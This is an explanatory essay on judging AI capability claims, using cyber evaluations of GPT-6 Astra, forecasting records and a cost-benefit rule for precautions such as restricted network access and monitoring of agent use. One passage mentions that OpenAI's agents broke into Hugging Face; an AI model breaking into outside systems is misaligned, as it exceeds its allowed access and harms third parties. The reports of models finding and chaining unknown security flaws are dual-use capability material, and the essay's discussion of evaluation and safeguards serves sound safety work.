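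OpenAI followed part of this order when it tested the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can produce working attacks on known security flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

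The fresh flaws made contamination a poor explanation, and the expert-led trials showed that the skill extended beyond the benchmark's format. None of this tested abilities outside computer security. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither solved any in the hardest class.

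### Recording predictions beforehand

Before each test, the laboratory and its critics should write down the result they expect and the score that counts as a pass. Otherwise, the laboratory can explain away a failure on the unrelated tasks by saying that they required knowledge of the world after all, and the critics can dismiss a pass by saying that the tasks were just more puzzles. A test can't support an explanation that fits every possible result equally well.

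METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, what several hypothetical test results would imply about future progress. The answers make it possible to check later whether someone changed their interpretation of a result after seeing it.

Recording predictions also makes it easier to tell when a result is surprising. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Because the institute had recorded its prediction, it could not easily claim afterwards that it had expected this result.

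The result was also partly due to a configuration error. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, by Mathur, reports that the error started the models further inside the network than the researchers intended. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so if it had the same head start, the error can't fully explain the result. Real ability and a faulty test can therefore occur together, although the calculation above treats them as alternatives. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't describe the versions available to the public. The institute plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network, which should show how much the head start helped.

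### Claims that shrank and forecasts that were too low

Early claims have often shrunk on a second look, as the ARC-AGI-1 scores of OpenAI's o3 and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model did.

AI models can also perform worse in ordinary work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam adjusted his OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Part of the gap may also arise because METR bases its task lengths on the times of generally skilled programmers, and a specialist can be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave the METR-based estimates three or four times as long as Naam's.

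Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so general pessimism about technology doesn't fully explain their error on AI.

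The institute's newer surveys found more underestimation. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the article that this was only 5 of 15 problems. The sample is small, but even the lower end of its 95% Wilson interval (15% to 58%) is above the 14% forecast for 2026.

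In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest 80% time horizon of any model would be by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

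Forecasters can correct themselves, however. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest run by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters expected a score of 57.1% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but the best model scored 67.5%. For 2023, the results on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell at the 66th and 41st percentiles of Steinhardt's own predictions, both fairly close to the middle. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts him among the best-calibrated forecasters in that experiment and says that superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

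Bolder predictions have been more accurate, though some expected progress to come sooner than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concludes that leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, graded their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

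These two records are compatible because forecasters underestimated how high scores would go, while many announcements overstated what the scores meant. The forecasting record is a good reason not to dismiss a score of 18 as impossible, but a weaker reason to attribute it to general intelligence.

It also comes mainly from families of models with years of earlier results. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The new puzzle system has no trend to extend, so its starting probability depends much more on judgement.

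Experts can also disagree about how far one result should change their minds. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI systems would be better researchers than any human team in 2027. Before METR's estimate, even the most bullish of the forecasters had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They warned that they had built their model in a hurry and that it might contain errors. Naam was much less impressed, partly because Anthropic had METR remove some of the most important evidence from its public report. A large change of mind can be right, but people should be more willing to reverse it when others can't check the evidence behind it.

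### Believing a claim and acting on it

Someone can think a claim is probably false and still have good reason to take precautions. In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking if:

probability that the claim is true > cost of the precaution ÷ harm it would prevent

Suppose keeping the puzzle system off the internet for a month would cost the laboratory $50,000, and would prevent $1 million of damage if the system had broad ability. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability of broad ability is above 5%. The laboratory should therefore take it at 16%, even though the system probably lacks broad ability. It could drop the precaution if a failed test lowered the probability to 4%.

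OpenAI faced a real decision of this kind in August 2026. Its safety rules call a model's cyber capability Critical if the model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On August 7, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level.

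OpenAI hadn't finished testing and did not claim that Astra had reached the threshold, but it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted network access and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were ready. On September 1, after the fresh benchmark and the expert trials, OpenAI designated Astra Critical.

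If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls. Later evidence supports the decision not to wait, but one correct warning isn't enough to estimate how often such warnings would be wrong. The early test results were also not the only cause of delay. OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra.

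### The case against treating every score as an alarm

"Cannot rule out" is a low standard, because nobody could rule out broad ability in the puzzle system at a probability of 16%, or even 4%. If 1,000 laboratories built systems like this one, and the illustrative numbers were right, 255 would announce a score this high, but only 40 of those systems would have broad ability. About five in six of the announcements would be false alarms, and people would probably soon start ignoring them.

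Precautions can also do harm. OpenAI admits that Astra's extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. A company that delays a useful model because of a misleading score leaves those defenders with weaker tools, while attackers may use another model instead.

Another objection is that a record score may only continue a familiar trend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that recent gains in AI hacking ability fit long-term trends and were not a sudden jump. It cites researchers who predicted in early 2025, largely correctly, that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. But a model can cross a dangerous threshold while staying on trend, and estimates of the trend can be wrong. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the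 AI Security Institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber time horizons from 8 months to 4.7 within three months, and that newer models then beat the revised projection.

The objections apply most strongly to expensive or irreversible responses and hardly at all to another test, which costs little and informs the next decision. If the system tested on twenty puzzles has no access to anything it could damage, its makers can reasonably begin with twenty new puzzles from an outside writer. If it can run programs on the company's network, they should restrict that access before testing whether the score of 18 reflects real ability.
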